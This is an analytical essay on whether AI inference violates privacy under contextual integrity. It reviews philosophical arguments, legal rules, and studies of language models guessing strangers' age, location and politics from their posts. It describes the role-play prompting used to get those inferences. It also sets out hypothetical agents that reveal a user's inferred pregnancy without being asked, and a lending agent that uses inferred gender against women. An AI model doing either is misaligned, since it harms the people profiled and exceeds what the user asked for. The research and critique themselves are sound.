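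They know that this sounds extreme and limit it considerably. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing: if a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, tasting his cooking may make it obvious whether he did. The right doesn't cover judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, because these are for other people to make. An infringement can also be justified overall, as when someone works out that their sister has lost her job and tells the family so that they can support her. The duty applies only if a person has reason to think that the information was private and that its subject would want it to stay private.

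These limits help with the hook-turn comment. A Melbourne driver who reads it and immediately recognises the manoeuvre has done nothing wrong. Someone who puts a pseudonymous writer's comment into a model to find out where the writer lives differs from the driver in deliberately seeking the answer, and the pseudonym is a reason to think the writer would object. The same distinction would apply if that person searched the writer's old posts by hand.

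This approach still depends on social norms. Rumbold and Wilson describe a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman in her garden with her hair down. She may consider it deeply private, while a neighbour in an English village does not know she would mind. They respond that a reasonable person should consider minority as well as majority norms and look for clues in the woman's other behaviour. An analyst applying contextual integrity would need much the same evidence.

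### The case against a right

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the opposite view. Under what Mainz calls the Inference Principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In Mainz's first example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, so he infers that Smith's don't. Smith didn't realise that mentioning dialysis would reveal this, and he would rather Tom didn't know. Mainz thinks Tom clearly hasn't violated Smith's privacy.

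In Mainz's second example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a machine-learning model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then uses the model to estimate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones has always kept his politics to himself, but Mainz again finds no violation.

He borrows his central argument from Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Tom learned about the dialysis legitimately, learned about kidneys from a textbook, and reasoned correctly. If every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how the result could be illegitimate.

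The weakness of this argument is that the inference is itself one of the steps. Anyone who thinks Holmes wronged Annabel denies that this step was legitimate, and good logic doesn't show that it was. Mainz also says that information is "closed under entailment", so a person who waives the right over some information waives it over whatever follows. The same kind of closure made the 2006 logic too restrictive, but here it extends permission instead of prohibition. Even if one accepts it, it doesn't cover the inference from owning a pickup truck to voting Republican, because the first doesn't entail the second.

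Mainz makes a stronger objection to Rumbold and Wilson by changing the example. In the new version, Tim knows the correlation before Jones moves in, and knows that he won't be able to stop himself from drawing the conclusion. Tim can't excuse the inference as unavoidable, because he could avoid learning what Jones drives. He would then seem to have a duty to look away from the driveway, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, which would be an absurd demand to make of a neighbour.

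Jones would be baffled if Tim covered his ears, but the demand is much less absurd when made of a company. A shop that knows what its analysts will do with receipts can decide not to link them to named customers, and few customers would complain.

Mainz also allows an exception that could leave many companies unprotected by his principle. If Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what he could infer from it, and knew that Smith was unaware of this and would object, we might say he had obtained the information by deception. A shop that offers loyalty cards so that it can infer things its customers don't expect is in a similar position.

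Supporters of a right against inference sometimes compare inference to looking into someone's locked safe with an X-ray device. They ask why, if the X-ray violates the person's privacy, learning the same thing from statistics should be acceptable. Mainz doesn't attempt a full answer, but suggests that the difference is whether the underlying information was obtained legitimately. That explains why the cases feel different, but it doesn't show that the person has less reason to object to the inference.

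### Freedom of thought, for people and for companies

The best-known objection to rules on inference is that they restrict thought. If Tom violates Smith's rights by concluding that Smith has bad kidneys, then merely having a thought can violate someone's rights. Most people reject that idea even for much worse thoughts. As Mainz points out, a racist thought doesn't violate anyone's rights, although acting on it may.

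Rumbold and Wilson can reply that they object to the effort a person makes to find something out, not to the state of knowing it. This reply works well for someone who searches through old posts, but less well for Holmes, whose effort consists entirely of thinking. A law that applied to him could also be enforced only by investigating the contents of his mind.

The objection gives a company's model much less protection. Mainz notes that Tim's computer makes the inference about Jones, while Tim only reads the output. He uses this to show that his principle doesn't depend on whether thoughts can violate rights. But it also means that freedom of thought doesn't protect the computer's calculation. A law could forbid Tim to run the program without forbidding him to believe anything about Jones, just as a law can forbid opening a letter without forbidding anyone to know what it says.

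The usual reasons for protecting thought don't apply to Target's pregnancy model either. Target chose to hire a statistician and build a score, whereas people can't choose all their thoughts. An inspector can read a company's code and logs without the intrusion on a person that policing thoughts would require. And scoring customers isn't central to anyone's life the way thinking is.

Some inferences by machines may not be fair targets for regulation. People use tools to think, and a historian might ask a language model where the author of an anonymous letter probably lived. A general ban would prevent a good deal of research and journalism, where the industry's free speech argument is strongest. A language model also makes some connections whether or not anyone wants them. It can hardly process a sentence about hook turns without drawing on what it learned about Melbourne. A workable rule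 would have to apply to asking for an answer, producing it or storing it, and would be easier to justify for an employer screening applicants than for a curious reader.

Mainz accepts that companies may do wrong with what they infer. For example, Facebook might use someone's inferred politics to manipulate their vote. But he doesn't think this makes the inference a violation of privacy. This seriously challenges the gap reading, because if the real wrong is manipulation or discrimination, a theory of privacy doesn't need to be extended to cover it.

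How much force this has depends on whether contextual integrity is meant to define privacy. In 2006 Nissenbaum and her co-authors didn't offer it as a full definition, so it could leave some wrongs for other theories to explain without being defective. But if privacy is appropriate flow, as she wrote in 2019, then Annabel's complaint about Holmes can't be about privacy. It is hard to say what else it is about, since Holmes has neither manipulated her nor treated her unfairly.

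### What existing rules attach to

In contextual integrity, law is one source of informational norms, so legal rules are evidence of which norms on inferred data already exist. These rules differ in what they restrict.

The purpose limits in HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restrict how information is used, as does the Computer Matching Act's duty to verify a match before cutting off someone's benefits. *Privacy by proxy*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes a similar rule in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a say when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Article 22 could cover an employer whose software rejects applicants by their inferred home city. It may not apply if a manager reads the software's answer and makes the decision, even though the applicant is no better off.

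Article 22 also assumes that the system has identified a particular person. IAPP gives the example of a system that infers a health risk for everyone in a ZIP code. Residents who had no contact with the system may be harmed by the result, but no existing law gives a neighbourhood its own right to privacy.

In 2022, the California attorney general issued Opinion No. 20-303, which commentators generally read as giving consumers a right to see the inferences that a business has generated about them internally. The right applies to inferences a business holds, so a shop could respect it and still compute pregnancy scores. Commentators generally read the EU Court of Justice's ruling in Case C-184/20, from the same year, as extending the GDPR's special protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned the online publication of declarations of interests, in which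 the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. Here the rule applied to passing on the lower-order data, much as if the norms for sexual orientation also applied to the partner's name.

Rules on making inferences are rarer. The GDPR's category of biometric data comes close, because an operator creates such data by processing a photograph in a particular way. Companies sometimes adopt such rules themselves. Datta describes Legalease, a policy language that Microsoft used to check how programs for its search engine, Bing, handled data. In a sample policy, programs may use a full IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection) to detect abuse, but may not combine it with account information. This forbids a step towards identifying someone, regardless of how the company would use the result.

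Legalease can enforce such a rule because an automated tool labels which kinds of data each program handles. Developers needed only about 200 annotations to label 60% of the system. But a ban on combining two fields is hard to apply to text. The hook-turn comment is a single item, and the rest of the inference comes from general knowledge already in the model.

Taken together, these rules support a use parameter more than a right not to have inferences made about oneself, because most of them let an organisation make an inference and then limit how it uses the result.

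That may come too late for some people. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* considers people whose abusers are trying to find them, sometimes with data brokers' help. Someone can infer enough to locate or target a person even from incomplete or inaccurate data, so keeping an address off the record may not be enough. An abuser is also unlikely to obey a rule about use. A ban on selling inferred addresses would stop a broker, and the new-type reading can justify that ban because the sale is a flow. But the ban wouldn't stop an abuser who runs a language model on the victim's posts himself.

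Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* therefore proposes to regulate models' ability to make sensitive inferences, as well as the data they use. It recommends broader definitions of covered data and enforceable impact assessments. This would place the duty on the companies that supply the models, which are easier to find than their users. But a model can place the writer in Melbourne because it has learned what a hook turn is, and a supplier can't remove that ability without also removing knowledge that a tourist planning to drive there might need. The supplier can train the model to refuse when someone asks where a pseudonymous writer lives, although the model would then have to distinguish that request from the historian's.

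## 2023 to 2025: language models guess personal attributes, and some guesses are wrong

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that anyone with access to a general-purpose language model could infer a stranger's age, income or home city from old forum comments. They trained no model for this, whereas Target had needed a statistician, a large store of purchase records and a model built to detect one thing. The researchers told each existing model that it was an expert investigator playing a guessing game, gave it one person's comments, and asked for its reasoning and its three best guesses about each attribute.

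### The Reddit profiles

The 5,814 comments, written from 2012 to early 2016, came from 520 public Reddit profiles. The researchers drew the profiles at random from users of 381 forums. They had picked forums likely to be revealing, such as those for particular cities, professions and stages of life. None of the eight attributes was medical or political.

GPT-4, the best of the nine models, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and had the right answer among its three guesses 95.2% of the time. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, scored 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. GPT-4's accuracy varied a good deal between attributes.

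| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age, usually to within five years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income, in one of five bands | 62.5% |

Two of the researchers had spent a total of 112 hours on the same profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4, answering eight requests at once, took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. These are 2023 prices.

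A separate test suggests that the lack of special training mattered little. In a 2018 competition to identify the sex of Twitter users from 100 of their tweets, the best entry for English text was trained on 3,000 labelled authors and reached 82.2% accuracy. GPT-4 reached 90.2% without such training, although on a different sample.

The researchers also tested something close to a rule about information types by running the comments through a Microsoft tool that deletes whatever it recognises as a place, an organisation, a date, an age or a sum of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The model could often still locate the author after almost everything of the type "location" was deleted, because the tool left in regional slang and similar clues.

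### What the accuracy measures

The two researchers read each Reddit profile, recorded the personal attributes they could infer, and rated how certain they were and how hard the task was. Unlike the models, they could see which forum a comment came from and could search online. Nobody asked the users whether the answers were true, so the accuracy figures measure how often a model agreed with a careful human reader. If a user had lied about living in Houston and the researchers had believed it, a model that answered Houston would have been counted as correct.

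Both researchers labelled about a quarter of the data, and they gave the same answer for 222 of the 246 attributes on which both felt reasonably certain.

The labels also cover only part of what a curious stranger might ask. Eight attributes for 520 people makes 4,160 possible answers, and the researchers scored the models only on the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain". A stranger could use the same prompt to request three guesses at each of the eight attributes for every profile, even where the comments contained no relevant evidence. The study didn't measure how many of the guesses outside those 1,066 cases would be right.

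For 311 of the original 1,184 labels, the author had more or less stated the fact, as in "I am 19 years old", so the model only had to repeat it, not infer it. GPT-4 also did well when it had to reason. On the five attributes that the researchers used to test the Microsoft tool, it was right 85% of the time where the author had stated the fact, 78% where a reader had to think, and 69% in the hardest cases.

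To protect the real users, the researchers published invented comments of the same kind. In one, the writer recalls watching the 1969 moon landing in the first year of primary school, which reveals their age. In another, a writer from Switzerland mentions having to do "RS", the army's recruit school, before university. Recruit school is compulsory only for men, which suggests the writer is male.

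### Results from 2026

Other researchers can't exactly repeat the early Reddit study because, as *SPARC* (2026) notes, the sensitive profiles were never released. Later studies often use SynthPAI, a public collection of over 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the voices of invented people.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, gave the same kind of direct prompt to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which guessed correctly 88.7% of the time on SynthPAI. They also tested it on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames, after filtering out comments that disclosed these facts directly. GPT-4o guessed correctly 92.1% of the time, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. The Reddit result is better evidence than the 2023 figures, at least for age and sex, because the correct answers came from the users themselves.

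Khan and colleagues also built a system that traces each inference back to the posts behind it. On the real profiles, it typically cited about 3% of what a user had written. Given only those posts, a model could recover the right answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. The clues are therefore often in a few posts, but in nearly half the cases the model needed more of the history. This makes the subject-flow reading difficult to apply, because it requires identifying what the user sent. There may be no message that contains the conclusion, as with the priest and his first confessor.

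It is also hard to tell which posts an inference came from. Two people judged whether sets of posts supported an inference, without knowing how the posts had been chosen. They accepted the cited posts 85% of the time and random posts 33% of the time. People can evidently find support for a conclusion in posts that had little to do with it, so a model's plausible explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

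### Everything from everything

Results of this kind encourage the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", and this belief is Engelmann and Nissenbaum's concern. They quote the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet, who considered whether every fact about a person might reveal every other.

If this were true, it would undermine any rule that gives different protection to different types of information, and privacy law in the European Union, the United States, Canada and China relies on such rules. A rule against sharing anything that reveals a pregnancy would have to cover all data, which is the problem that *Origin Privacy* set out to avoid. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use "privacy nihilism" for the view that we should therefore give up protecting information by type.

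The threat is most serious for the subject-flow reading, on which each message would become a flow of every type at once. The new-type reading applies its norms to the conclusion, and "she is pregnant" is recognisably a statement about pregnancy whatever it was inferred from. A rule about who may pass that statement on would still make sense even if everything revealed everything. If nihilism were right, though, there would be no hope of preventing the inference by guarding particular kinds of lower-order data.

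Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that the premise is false. They argue that many of the most impressive results depend on what they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complicated human trait to fit whatever data is at hand, even if the data represents the trait badly or is unrelated to it.

Their main example is a 2017 study by Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth, who claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photographs. Reece and Danforth paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" groups by their answers, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart by the hues of their photographs.

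The first problem is the choice of data. Photographs are easy to obtain, but no account of depression defines it as a preference for certain colours. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare this choice to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Labelling is another problem. The questionnaire is clinically validated, but doctors use it together with interviews, a medical history and physical examinations. A classifier trained on the questionnaire alone learns to predict its score rather than a diagnosis. Other projects ask paid workers to assign a race to each photographed face and settle disagreements by majority vote, which makes a contested category look like a fact.

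The developers then measure accuracy against labels they produced themselves, so the evaluation hides the earlier shortcuts. Someone also has to choose a cut-off for turning probabilities into classifications. If the model gives a person an 80% chance of being depressed, raising the cut-off from 79% to 81% changes that person's classification from depressed to healthy.

Errors can also accumulate when one inference is the basis for another. One project used a phone's motion sensor to infer that the phone's owner was walking, then used the walking to infer how the owner felt. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time.

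Engelmann and Nissenbaum don't deny that AI makes some good inferences. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to a shared database since 1971. It works because experts had spent decades deciding what to measure and how.

An insurer might answer that it needs only a reliable correlation, not a concept. Some insurers set premiums partly by credit scores, and they would presumably admit that a credit score doesn't measure how carefully someone drives. Conceptual overfitting is a strong objection to the claim that a model can detect depression in a photograph. It is a weaker objection to a company using the model's predictions to save money, whatever those predictions measure. Many uses of inferred data are of this second kind.

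### Home cities and political parties

Very little of this applies to guessing home cities from ordinary text. The meaning of "home city" is clear, and anyone can check the traffic rules to see why a remark about a hook turn is relevant. Staab and colleagues did take one of the shortcuts, because they worked out the correct answers themselves from the same comments. A researcher could fix this by asking the users where they lived, but there is no equally simple way to establish who is depressed.

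Political orientation is a harder case. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether people were closer to the Republicans or the Democrats from only what they had written on other subjects. Its F1 score was 0.685 for 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared a party and 0.799 for about 2,000 Reddit users. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect model would score 1.

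The charge of conceptual overfitting partly holds. On Reddit, nobody had declared a party, so the researchers inferred one from whether a user's comments were popular in a conservative forum or a Democratic one. The model also had to choose between two parties, although many Americans support neither. Sorting people into two camps, when they have already shown that they belong to one, is a much narrower task than predicting political orientation.

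The text was more relevant evidence than the shape of a face, though. On Debate.org, GPT-4o guessed people's politics nearly as well from arguments about religion (0.742) as from arguments about politics (0.750), and did worse with sport, music and fashion. The texts for which it guessed with high confidence included words such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". A person's views on religion are related to their politics, and in the United States of the 2020s their views on electric cars may be too. But a score of 0.685 still means that the model was wrong about roughly three people in ten.

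A small study suggests that models may be cautious about the wrong attributes. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) had 15 Japanese ChatGPT users ask it for a profile of themselves based on their past conversations. One version of the model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was most cautious about facts that users could easily have shown to be wrong. It declined to infer a place of origin for seven participants and a gender for six, but never declined to infer personality or values. Participants gave about 72% of its inferences one of the top two ratings on a six-point scale, but almost anyone can recognise themselves in a general description of a personality. With only 15 participants, the study proves little.

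Engelmann and Nissenbaum are right that AI can't infer everything from everything, but ordinary text often reveals facts with a clear meaning, such as age or home city. The type of a comment is therefore a poor guide to what its readers can learn from it.

### What the reply says about the five parameters

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept this more modest claim. They write that AI's power to draw inferences poses "unprecedented challenges" to regulation, even if nihilism is wrong. They argue that the challenge is greatest for approaches that depend on information type alone. Under contextual integrity, a regulator can also use all four of the other parameters.

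They point out that some rules already do this. HIPAA specifies which professionals may receive health information. The duties of lawyers and teachers cover what they learn in those roles. A company that obtains data by serving customers could likewise be limited to using it in that capacity. Such a restriction is justified if it serves the purposes of the context, not simply because it reduces the number of inferences.

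This works fairly well for employers, because they have a recognised role and people widely agree on some things they shouldn't know. It does nothing about a private person, acting in no particular role, who puts a stranger's comments into a model.

Some of their examples are also restrictions on use, which go beyond the five parameters. They note that HIPAA limits what recipients may do with health information, and that researchers promise their subjects to handle data only in certain ways. They ask for all five parameters to be specified, but never say who the sender is when a model infers something. Their closing argument is more useful to regulators, but it doesn't settle whether an inference is a flow.

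### A false pregnancy

Conceptual overfitting eases worries about what AI can discover, but it harms the people AI describes. The weaker the link between the data and a trait, the more of them AI will label falsely.

Truth isn't the only thing that can go missing. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, argues that the usual accuracy score adds together two very different kinds of correct answer:

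Acc = L · RA + G

Here L is the share of questions whose answers the public record supports, RA is the share of those that the system gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck, without that support. In a test of six systems with 128 questions about 16 invented companies, 56 of the questions were never answered correctly by any system. Always giving the most common answer would match most of each system's score. Luck accounted for even more of the correct answers in a test with invented people. One independent researcher ran these tests on made-up data, so the proportions may not carry over to real profiles, but the distinction between supported and lucky answers does.

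In a hypothetical case, three employees of the same firm post on a public forum. Carla, who is pregnant, writes that she no longer likes coffee and feels sick every morning. Dana writes the same thing, but she isn't pregnant and has been reacting badly to a new medicine. Erin is pregnant but has written only about football. A personnel officer gives all their posts to a language model, which classifies all three employees as pregnant. The officer tells the employees' manager, who passes them over for promotion.

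| Employee | Did information about a pregnancy pass from her? | Do norms for pregnancy cover what the officer told the manager? | Could a use restriction cover the manager's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla: pregnant, and her posts suggest it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana: not pregnant, but her posts suggest it | No, only misleading evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Erin: pregnant, but her posts don't suggest it | No | Yes | Yes |

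The subject-flow reading can explain only Carla's complaint. Dana had no pregnancy to send information about, and Erin sent none about hers.

Benthall's definition would let a defender say that Dana sent evidence, but mutual information is an average, which conceals cases like hers. At the invented shop from the earlier example, the logarithm in the formula is about +4.8 bits for a pregnant customer who buys both lotion and vitamins, and about −1.1 bits for one who isn't pregnant. The second figure is negative because the purchases made the shop more confident of something false. It seems perverse to call this a flow of information about her pregnancy. The defender could widen the norm to cover any signs of pregnancy, including misleading ones, which would help Dana but still leave out Erin.

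Under the new-type reading, the three women's cases are alike. The officer sent the manager a statement about a pregnancy, and the norms for such statements apply whether or not it was true. Similarly, people would hardly accept a laboratory error as a defence if a clinic sent an employer a patient's HIV test result. An information type should therefore depend on a statement's content, not its accuracy. If the manager had run the model alone, however, there would be no later flow for the norms to cover, so the new-type reading would not help any of the three women.

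Unlike the others, Dana can also complain that the statement is false. A norm about who may receive the statement doesn't address that complaint, because limiting who sees it doesn't correct it. She needs a duty of accuracy, such as the Computer Matching Act's requirement that an agency check a match before acting on it.

On the gap reading, the answer depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is coming to know a private fact, the officer hasn't wronged Dana, because there was no such fact to know. Rumbold and Wilson think the wrong is the effort to find out, which would be the same for all three, although it is a little strange to say that someone infringed Dana's right over information that didn't exist. A use restriction avoids this puzzle. The firm could forbid managers to treat a woman differently because they believe she is pregnant. Datta's test for proxy use also covers women who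 turn out not to be pregnant, because it checks whether the evidence is associated with pregnancy in general.

### Whether harm requires truth

Dana lost the promotion just as Carla did, so a false inference can also cause harm. Some kinds of harm require a true inference, though. An abuser who infers the wrong city won't find the person he is looking for, but he may frighten somebody else.

False inferences also cause harms of their own. To convince her manager that she isn't pregnant, Dana may have to explain why she has been feeling sick, and so reveal which medicine she takes. The false inference would then have led her to disclose true information about her health, which is a flow on any definition. Carla is harmed too, because if Dana can deny the rumour and Carla can't honestly do so, the manager will learn from Carla's silence that she is pregnant.

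Part of the damage comes from how people record a guess. If a file gives a customer a 55% chance of being pregnant and she turns out not to be, the file is wrong only if somebody has replaced the figure with the word "pregnant". Language models can give a rough indication of how uncertain a guess is. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its own confidence, its guesses about political party were no better than chance for the texts it was least sure of, and scored above 0.8 for those it was most sure of. A manager who receives only the label can't tell how confident the model was. A norm could require anyone who passes on the label to include the confidence rating, which would at least give Dana's manager a reason to doubt the label.

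## 2025 and 2026: what is sent, and to whom, when an assistant draws an inference

The personnel officer who asked a model about three employees' posts got one answer and chose to pass it on. An AI assistant in 2026 may keep notes on its user between conversations and send emails on the user's behalf. It can infer something in one conversation, save it, and reveal it in another without anyone deciding to disclose it.

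A hypothetical user, Nora, writes to her assistant that she feels sick every morning and asks what she could drink instead of coffee. The assistant infers that she is probably pregnant, tells her so, and saves a note. Two weeks later she asks it to email her manager to postpone a work trip, and the email gives her pregnancy as the reason.

### One inference in seven steps

Nora is the data subject at every step, but the other four parameters change. The provider is the company that runs the assistant.

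| Step | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Is it a flow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nora asks about coffee | Nora | The provider | Morning nausea | To get an answer, on the provider's terms | Yes |
| 2. The model represents a likely pregnancy internally | Nobody | Nobody | Likely pregnancy, not yet in words | None | No |
| 3. The model writes "probably pregnant" in its reasoning trace | The provider | Nora or the provider's staff, if they can read the trace | Likely pregnancy | The rules on who may read traces | Only if it reaches someone |
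| 4. The assistant tells Nora | The provider | Nora | Likely pregnancy | In reply to her question | Yes |
| 5. The assistant saves a note in its memory | Nobody | Nobody, if only her assistant uses the memory | Likely pregnancy | Her memory settings | Usually not |
| 6. The assistant retrieves the note to write the email | The provider, as health adviser | The provider, as secretary | Likely pregnancy | Unclear | Disputed |
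| 7. The assistant emails the manager | The assistant, on Nora's behalf | The manager | Pregnancy | Unclear, since Nora asked for an email but not for this disclosure | Yes |

Nora's question, the assistant's reply and the email to her manager all pass information from one party to another, so they are flows under Nissenbaum's definition. The question is about nausea, but the reply and the email are about pregnancy. The information changes type inside the model, where nobody receives anything.

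Information can flow even when no readable text is sent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an insurer's assistant that first converts a question into a vector, a list of numbers, to search for relevant documents. Other researchers have shown that most of the original text can be recovered from such a vector, so a provider that sends it to another company's database has in effect sent the question. The numbers inside Nora's assistant are different only because they stay with the provider.

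The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Nobody receives a trace that the provider deletes unread, but if an employee reads it, information has passed between two parts of the same company, which can still be a flow. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of how American AI companies refer users to the authorities, divides the process into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. At the review stage, it names the company as the sender and the company's own review staff as the recipient. Detection comes before any employee has read anything and is presumably an inference about what the user might do.

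### Whether a model can be a recipient

The table names the provider as the recipient of Nora's question, even though the provider's staff may never read it. Organisations often receive information without anyone reading it. When a laboratory's computer sends a test result to a hospital's computer, for example, the hospital owes the patient confidentiality from that moment, even if no doctor has opened the file.

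The model is harder to treat as the recipient than the provider is, although people often talk about telling things to an assistant. A party in Nissenbaum's theory acts in some capacity, such as physician or tenant, and has the duties that come with it. A provider can promise confidentiality and be held responsible for breaking the promise. Although a model can follow an instruction to keep something confidential, only the provider or the user can be held responsible if it fails.

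Counting models as parties would also make the number of flows depend on engineering decisions. Suppose Nora's assistant uses one model to summarise her messages and another to write replies. The word "pregnant" would then flow from the first to the second. If the provider merged the models, that flow would disappear, but Nora would be no better or worse off.

Even if a model can be a recipient, it would be both sender and recipient when it infers that Nora is pregnant, so no information passes from one party to another.

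Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, in *Position*, criticise studies that treat an AI agent as the sender without specifying its capacity or role in a context. Their criticism is fair, but a general-purpose assistant's role is hard to specify, which is a further difficulty with making the model a sender. Within an hour, the same assistant may advise Nora about nausea, draft a letter for her and look for a flight, and people would expect different things of a nurse, a secretary and a travel agent.

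### Memory and changes of role

Saving the note doesn't normally send it to anyone, but it turns a passing guess into a record. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an organisation should let people correct or erase an inference an agent keeps in memory. This would help Nora if the note was wrong and she had a stomach illness.

Other people may also have access to what an assistant remembers. The insurer's system stores earlier answers and can reuse them when another claims officer asks a similar question, so an answer about one customer's claim could reach an officer who had no reason to see it. If Nora's employer provided her assistant and could read its memory, saving the note would send it to the employer.

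The inference can happen outside the conversation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* that a memory system may combine clues when it writes or updates its records. If one of Nora's messages mentioned nausea and another a hospital appointment, the software that tidies up her notes could merge them into "attending antenatal clinic" without anyone asking it a question.

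Retrieving the note for the email is the hardest step to classify. A company doctor who is also the firm's personnel manager might learn in a consultation that an employee is pregnant, then remember it the next day when deciding on a promotion. Most people would object. For Nissenbaum, the capacity in which someone acts is what matters, so one could say that the information passed from the doctor to the manager, although they are the same person.

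This argument depends on the two roles already being separate. A doctor's duties exist whether or not she also manages staff, but a general-purpose assistant has separate roles only if its provider builds them, for example by keeping health notes apart from work notes. Without that separation, an analyst who describes the retrieval as a flow from "health adviser" to "secretary" has invented both parties. It would be simpler to say that the assistant shouldn't use health notes for work emails, but that is a restriction on use rather than on flow.

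### Asking about oneself and about someone else

When Nora asks what her messages suggest about her health, she is both the data subject and the recipient. She can tell the assistant if it is wrong and decide whether to tell anyone else. The reply could still upset her, or someone could read it over her shoulder, but it is hard to find a privacy norm against telling people what they have asked to know about themselves. The more serious risk is that the assistant keeps the answer and later uses it in another task.

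Now suppose Nora's colleague Owen pastes a month of her messages into his own assistant and asks whether she is pregnant. This creates two flows: Owen sends the provider her messages, which she wrote for him, and the provider sends Owen a conclusion about her. Nora is not the sender or recipient in either flow. She may have no account with that provider, and she will probably never find out what the conclusion was.

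An analyst can object to both flows, because the messages have reached a new recipient and Owen has learned something that Nora chose not to tell him. Pasting in only public posts would have made the first objection much weaker but left the second just as strong.

Some designers build this distinction into their systems. Al Ameen's tool for finding what a person's online records reveal runs on that person's own computer and gives no answers about anyone else in the records, including family and friends. He also says any deployment should require proof that the user owns the records. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests models on privacy problems involving several people, where information from one person may concern another.

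A ban on all questions about other people would be too broad, though. A mother might ask whether her son's messages suggest that his classmates are bullying him, or a woman might ask whether several anonymous threats have the same author. The norms for these requests depend on who is asking and why, and an assistant often knows both only from what the user says.

### Judging the answer as a flow

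Owen's case suggests that an analyst can treat the assistant's answer as a flow in its own right, without deciding whether Nora sent information about her pregnancy when she wrote her messages. In this flow, the provider is the sender, Owen is the recipient and Nora is the data subject. The information type is pregnancy, and the transmission principle is the condition on which the provider answers such questions.

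This follows the new-type reading but makes it more useful by identifying a flow much sooner after the inference. On this account, when a stranger asks where the author of the hook-turn comment lives, the provider's reply is already a flow of a home city, so a norm can apply even if the stranger tells no one else.

Like the new-type reading in general, the proposal covers false inferences. It is easy to check, because an auditor can read an answer, whereas nobody can reliably identify everything a model represents internally. It also places the duty on a company that can train its assistant to refuse.

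But the proposal doesn't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer. If Owen puts the question to a downloaded model on his laptop, no provider sends him the answer, and the company that released the model doesn't know that he asked.

Naming the provider as the sender completes the tuple but doesn't determine which norms apply, because the provider's role is also uncertain. If it resembles a private detective, it should probably refuse to investigate a colleague's pregnancy, but if it is more like the publisher of a medical handbook, it has only explained what certain symptoms can mean.

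An answer may also reveal an inference without stating it. Suppose the assistant leaves the pregnancy out of the email, but writes that Nora can't fly after March and would prefer meetings to start at eleven. A manager who has had children may work out that she is pregnant. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI agents, lists three typical ways an agent violates privacy: sending too much, sending to too wide an audience, and, as here, omitting the protected fact but giving the recipient enough context to deduce it.

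Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow simulates what the recipient would infer. This resembles closure in the 2006 logic but is less restrictive, because it considers only what a particular recipient could deduce, not what anyone could. How well it works depends on how accurately the agent judges what the manager already knows. It also requires the agent to make the sensitive inference itself, since an agent that never considered pregnancy couldn't tell that the email reveals it. A complete ban on inferring pregnancies would therefore rule out one way of keeping them private.

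### An attribute that nobody states

Judging answers also misses cases like the shop's coupons, where an unstated inference changes how someone is treated. Nora may be grateful if her assistant infers that she is pregnant and leaves soft cheese out of her recipes, but she may be angry if a shopping assistant makes the same inference and puts expensive prams at the top of her search results or offers her a higher price.

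In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a lender uses an agent to read repayment histories, write reminders and recommend which accounts to freeze or pass to debt collectors. The lender has no record of borrowers' gender, but the agent infers it from their names while choosing the tone of a reminder. It then recommends harsh treatment for women more often than for men with the same repayment risk. A human reviewer checks about 300 of these recommendations a day.

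In one of those recommendations, the agent sends the reviewer a proposal to freeze a borrower's account, for the purpose of managing the loan. This description in the five parameters is the same whether or not the borrower's inferred gender affected the proposal, so even a careful mapping of the flow can't expose the problem.

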